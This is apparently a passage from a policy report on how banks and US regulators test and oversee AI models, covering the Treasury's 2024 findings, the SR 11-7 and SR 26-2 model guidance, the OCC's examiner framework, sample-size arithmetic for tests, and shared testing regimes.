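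The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important limit. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but under its agreement it can publish only what it finds in released models.

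## The testing gap the US Treasury described, and the frameworks issued since

A bank that licenses a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic has to decide whether the model is fit to handle its customers' applications. It can read what the assessors inside those companies publish, but it has no assessors of its own there. In 2024 the US Treasury found that financial firms had little guidance on testing such systems.

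### The 2024 report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave the U.S. Department of the Treasury 150 days to publish best practices for managing the cybersecurity risks that AI creates for financial institutions. The Treasury based its report on 42 interviews from late 2023 with financial firms of all sizes, trade associations, consultants and companies that sell AI or security services. The report concentrates on cybersecurity and fraud. It leaves out consumer protection, financial stability and unequal treatment of different groups, which include the main worries about an opaque credit model.

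Most of the firms said that advanced models, especially generative AI, were hard to explain, so they were using generative AI mainly where nobody was likely to ask how it had reached an output. Industry representatives wanted research into ways of explaining such systems. The Treasury suggested that robust testing and auditing could be among these ways, but added that there "seems to be a lack of an appropriate comprehensive framework" for testing and auditing black-box AI.

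The Treasury's finding is good evidence that practitioners felt they lacked a framework, but weaker evidence that no suitable one existed, because the Treasury relied heavily on what participants told it. It warned that their observations reflected perceptions and were not an authoritative assessment of how firms use AI. Participants also disagreed about what "artificial intelligence" meant.

The Treasury advised that, until someone found a workable way to explain black-box systems, firms should keep their training data clean and use generative AI only when explanations were unnecessary. Firms that followed this advice strictly would not use generative AI to refuse loans, because US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusals. But a system can do harm even when nobody needs an explanation. A bank has little need to know why its AI loan agent worded an email to an applicant's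 employer as it did, yet the email could still reveal the applicant's debts.

### Six criteria for a framework

The Treasury described the missing framework in two sentences and gave six criteria. The framework should guide a firm in assessing a system's inputs, outputs, training and underlying model. It should also be repeatable and suit firms of different sizes and complexity. The Treasury did not elaborate, so the table gives a possible meaning of each criterion for the bank's credit model.

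| Criterion | What the bank would check | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether application data are accurate and resemble the data the vendor used to build the model | Its own records and a description of the vendor's data |
| Outputs | Whether approved borrowers repay, and whether approval rates differ between groups | Black-box access and repayment records |
| Training | Which past borrowers the vendor used, and how it recorded defaults | Outside-the-box access |
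| The model itself | How the model combines income with other facts | White-box access |
| Repeatable | Whether another tester gets a similar result, and whether the result holds after an update | A written procedure |
| Suits firms of all sizes | Whether a bank with few specialists could carry out the assessment | Shared tests or outside help |

With black-box access and its own records, the bank could assess the outputs and part of the inputs, but it would depend on the vendor for the training and the model itself. Even with clear instructions, few buyers could therefore carry out the framework the Treasury described without a vendor's help.

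The firms wanted vendors of generative AI to provide a standard description, similar to the nutrition label on food, of what data was used to train the model, where the data came from and what the vendor would do with anything a customer submitted. The Treasury promised only to consider, with NIST and other agencies, whether to explore this further. Even with a label, the bank would have to trust the vendor's account.

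The last criterion is hard for some institutions to meet. One large firm told the Treasury that about 400 of its employees worked on AI for preventing fraud, while some smaller institutions had trouble getting their own data from their core providers, the companies that run their basic banking systems. These smaller institutions would struggle to compile the historical records that many audits need.

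A small bank also needs as many test cases as a large one to reach the same conclusion. By the rule of three, a bank that receives 600 loan applications a year would need five years of applications without a failure to show that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. It could create more test cases, but only if it had the staff. A framework can reduce the paperwork for small firms, but not the number of tests needed for a given level of confidence.

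### The Treasury's later documents

In December 2024 the Treasury published a broader study, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (Jensen and Laxton, 2024). It covered the uses, opportunities and risks of AI across the sector, and again discussed smaller firms' lack of resources and dependence on outside suppliers. It did not give banks a framework for testing a particular model.

In early 2026, the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which has 230 control objectives, along with a lexicon of AI terms. The Global Treasurer's *The US Treasury's New AI Playbook* dates the release to 1 March and describes the documents as a key deliverable of the White House's AI Action Plan. An accompanying paper covered explainability, a topic on which the industry had requested research in 2024.

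The new framework, which is voluntary, adapts NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to finance. The Treasury had promised in 2024 to help NIST with this work.

A control objective describes a result that a firm's procedures should achieve. Under the framework, firms should test and validate models before use and monitor them afterwards. They should also measure performance, fairness, robustness and explainability against documented criteria, and assess how vendors test and update their products. This meets much of what the Treasury asked for in 2024, since an audit needs stated criteria and a bank can ask its vendor for specific evidence.

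An objective does not fully specify a test. If the bank has to measure its credit model's fairness against documented criteria, it must still choose a definition of fairness, a tolerance, the number of applications to test, and what to presume if the evidence is inconclusive. One bank might tolerate a gap of 2 percentage points between men and women, and another 5. Both could document their criteria and measure the model against them, but a model with a 3-point gap would fail at the first bank and pass at the second.

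### The 2011 and 2026 guidance on models

Bank regulators already had general guidance on models, usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13.

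The 2011 guidance already covered much of what the Treasury found missing. According to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the guidance divided a model into three components, which take in data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and report the results. These correspond closely to the inputs, the model and the outputs. The guidance also told banks to obtain evidence from vendors about how they had developed their models. So in 2024 banks already had a list of things to examine, but they lacked a way to examine the middle component when nobody could understand how it worked. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found this problem in several countries' guidelines.

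Sullivan & Cromwell describe the main changes in 2026 as follows.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Most quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules |
| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets in 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion |
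| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice, such as linking their pay to the quality of their reviews | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Models from vendors | Obtain development evidence, validate independently and plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and compare its results with what happens |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned, because the guidance predates generative AI | Excluded |

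The new guidance also explains how to decide which models deserve the most attention. A bank considers a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions. A model used to decide on $2 billion of loans has far more exposure than one used to predict how many customers will visit a branch. The bank might only need to keep the second model on a list and watch for signs that it has become more important. This is a sensible way to save effort, but even a small loan portfolio can matter a great deal to the people applying for the loans.

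If the bank in the example were American, its credit model would fall within the guidance's definition because it is a complex statistical method and does not generate text, but its loan agent would fall outside the definition even if it made the same decisions about the same applicants. If the bank had less than $30 billion in assets, the agencies would expect the guidance to be less relevant to the credit model, unless the bank's models were unusually numerous or complex.

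OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several other documents that the agencies withdrew, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. That guidance was the only withdrawn document devoted to the kind of model in the bank's example.

Supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from the new guidance. The agencies can still act if a bank breaks the law, or if poor management of its models amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An American bank could therefore skip an annual review of its credit model without breaching the guidance, but the agencies could act if the model then approved thousands of people who could not repay and the losses threatened the bank.

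In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described this request as planned.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that addresses generative and agentic AI. *Super Intelligence* explains that the April guidance applies to other AI models, so the new framework is more relevant to generative and agentic ones.

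"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI, taken from Executive Order 14434, which the White House posted in September 2026 and the Federal Register published on 2 October. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the OCC applies the new term to everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, which would include the bank's credit model. The firms told the Treasury in 2024 that they needed a common vocabulary, so it is unhelpful to rename AI with a term that already means something else to researchers.

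The framework has 16 components, including data governance, testing, vendor risk and performance monitoring. The OCC does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the loan agent approves unsuitable borrowers, for example, that adds to the bank's ordinary credit risk.

The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the authority people give them and the amount of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This improves on the Treasury's interim advice, which depended on whether anyone needed an explanation. The agent that emails an employer would get more scrutiny because a mistaken email can do serious harm and nobody can undo it.

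Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, sets out what a bank may consider under each component. Applied to the loan agent, the process might look like this:

1. Define the purpose. Before using the agent, the bank writes down what it may do, which data it may read, who may start it and when a person must step in. It could allow the agent to read bank statements and email applicants, but forbid it to contact employers without consent.
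2. Classify the risk. The bank considers how serious a wrong decision would be, whether staff could reverse it, how sensitive the data are and how well anyone can explain the result.
3. Choose the human oversight. A member of staff could approve each decision before it takes effect, which the OCC calls "human in the loop". Alternatively, staff could watch the agent at work and intervene when necessary, which it calls "human on the loop".
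4. Validate the model. The bank can borrow principles from the guidance on other models. It may need to adapt them because the agent can give different answers to the same application and the vendor may keep updating it.
5. Test the agent. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of the tests may depend on how material the use is.
6. Monitor it. The bank tracks the agent's average performance and watches for rare events that could cause serious harm.

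The first step is probably the most useful to a tester. Once the bank has forbidden the agent to contact employers without consent, any email that does so is a clear failure, and the tester can count how many of 3,000 simulated cases produce one. Without a written limit, the bank and its vendor could argue about whether the email was acceptable.

Monitoring rare events as well as averages is also good advice, because an agent that handles 99.9% of applications properly could still disclose private information about one applicant in 1,000.

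The fifth step gives the bank much less guidance. It lists what to consider when planning tests, but doesn't specify how many cases to run or which result would be good enough. The fourth step works only if the vendor tells the bank about updates.

The framework imposes no duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. Banks still have good reason to read it, because it shows which subjects an examiner might raise. Morrison Foerster makes a similar point. Examiners should adjust their work to each bank's size and complexity, which ought to help community banks, the small local banks with the fewest specialists.

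The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### How the documents compare with the six criteria

The table scores the four documents that set out how to manage or assess models. "Yes" means a document points banks or examiners to the subject, even if only as a suggestion. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

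| | 2011 model guidance | Treasury framework (early 2026) | 2026 model guidance | OCC examiner framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | ? | ? | Yes |
| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partly, through evidence from vendors | ? | Yes | Partly, through data governance |
| The model itself | Yes | Partly, through explainability | Yes | Partly, through borrowed principles |
| Repeatable | Partly: yearly reviews, but no single test | Partly: documented criteria | No set interval or procedure | No set procedure |
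| Suits firms of all sizes | Partly: simpler approach for limited use of models | ? | Partly: aimed at banks above $30 billion | Yes |
| Covers generative AI | Predates it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Status | Non-binding; replaced | Voluntary | Non-binding | Non-binding; written for examiners |

The documents cover outputs best, which outsiders can observe. The 2011 guidance scores highest on the four subjects to assess, but regulators wrote it for models whose inner workings a specialist could usually examine. Among the current documents, the OCC's comes closest to the Treasury's description for generative AI. Overall, the documents are weakest on repeatability because none of them sets out a common procedure that would let two banks compare results.

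The laws that do bind banks mostly concern results. Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, must not discriminate unlawfully and must operate safely and soundly. A bank can follow the guidance and still break any of these laws, and testing is one of the few ways to detect a violation before it harms customers.

Without a common procedure, banks can report the same test result based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose two banks buy the same loan agent and test whether it discloses private information, one with 30 independent cases and the other with 3,000. Neither finds a failure, so both can tell an examiner that the agent passed. But the first bank has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%, while the second has shown that it is below about 0.1%. If each bank's agent handles 50,000 applications a year, the first bank's result is consistent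 with up to about 5,000 disclosures a year, and the second's with up to about 50.

An alert examiner would notice the difference and could object that 30 cases are too few for such a consequential use. Another might accept them, and the OCC leaves the decision to examiners' judgement.

### Whether flexible principles are enough

There are good reasons not to bring back the old approach. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people saw the 2011 guidance as too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, argues that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed thoughtful use of them. Annual validation also suits a model that changes once a year better than one its vendor updates monthly.

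Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, observes that regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are developing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but adds that banks must still confront the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more optimistic and thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need to check that these systems operate safely. Both wrote before the OCC issued its framework.

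The American Banker article supports no longer applying the old guidance to language models, but opposes leaving nothing in its place. Examiners would still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI, and who inside the bank can challenge the results. The bank would have to answer without knowing what the examiners expected. The OCC's framework partly addresses this complaint, because banks can now see the questions examiners are likely to ask, though not what would count as a good answer.

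The article also doubts that calling a document "guidance" makes it optional. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Examiners could come to treat the new documents as expectations too. The regulators' promise not to criticise banks for departing from the April guidance makes this less likely than it was under the 2011 version, which had no such promise.

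In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. If examiners can't easily object to a weak test, a framework that relies on their judgement will achieve less.

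Models change quickly, which is a good reason not to set fixed pass marks. A limit set for the models of 2024 might be too lenient for those of 2026, or might concern an ability that no longer matters. Regulators could still standardize how banks report tests, because the arithmetic behind the rule of three does not depend on how a model works. They could ask every bank to record the claim it tested, the version of the model, its access to the model, the number of independent cases and the number of failures, while letting each bank choose its own tolerance.

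Such a requirement would have shown whether a bank tested 30 cases or 3,000. A bank could still choose easy cases, so examiners would need to judge whether the cases resembled real use, but they could start with comparable facts. The requirement would also add to the work of small banks.

### A common test for shared models

Banks that use the same general-purpose model could also share some of the testing. The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England and the British government were considering a common testing regime for such models. About 75% of UK financial firms use AI. The proposal is meant to make US-developed models less opaque and spare each lender from having to test them alone. It is separate from the AI-specific stress tests that a parliamentary committee recommended in January.

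Common testing would address the two criteria that individual banks find hardest to meet, because everyone could rely on the same procedure and a small bank could use the results without hiring specialists. Suppose 100 banks each run 30 tests of one model and find no failures. If the tests are independent and cover the same version and task, the combined results provide as much evidence as 3,000 tests by a single bank.

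A national testing body might also get better access to training data. A developer has little reason to show this data to one small lender, but more reason to show it to a body whose assessment affects a whole country's banks. The developer could still refuse unless the law gave the body a right to see the data.

The results would apply only to the model, not to what a bank builds around it. One bank might use the model to summarise complaints, while another connects it to customers' accounts and lets it send emails. Both would start from the same results, but the second would have to test how its agent behaves with those tools. Konrad and colleagues' advice to authorise specific uses, never a model in general, applies here too.

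If a single test missed a fault, every bank that relied on it could miss that fault too. The testing body would need to keep its questions private, as Gray Swan does, and replace them regularly. It should also let some banks use different tests, because their results could show that the common test had stopped working.
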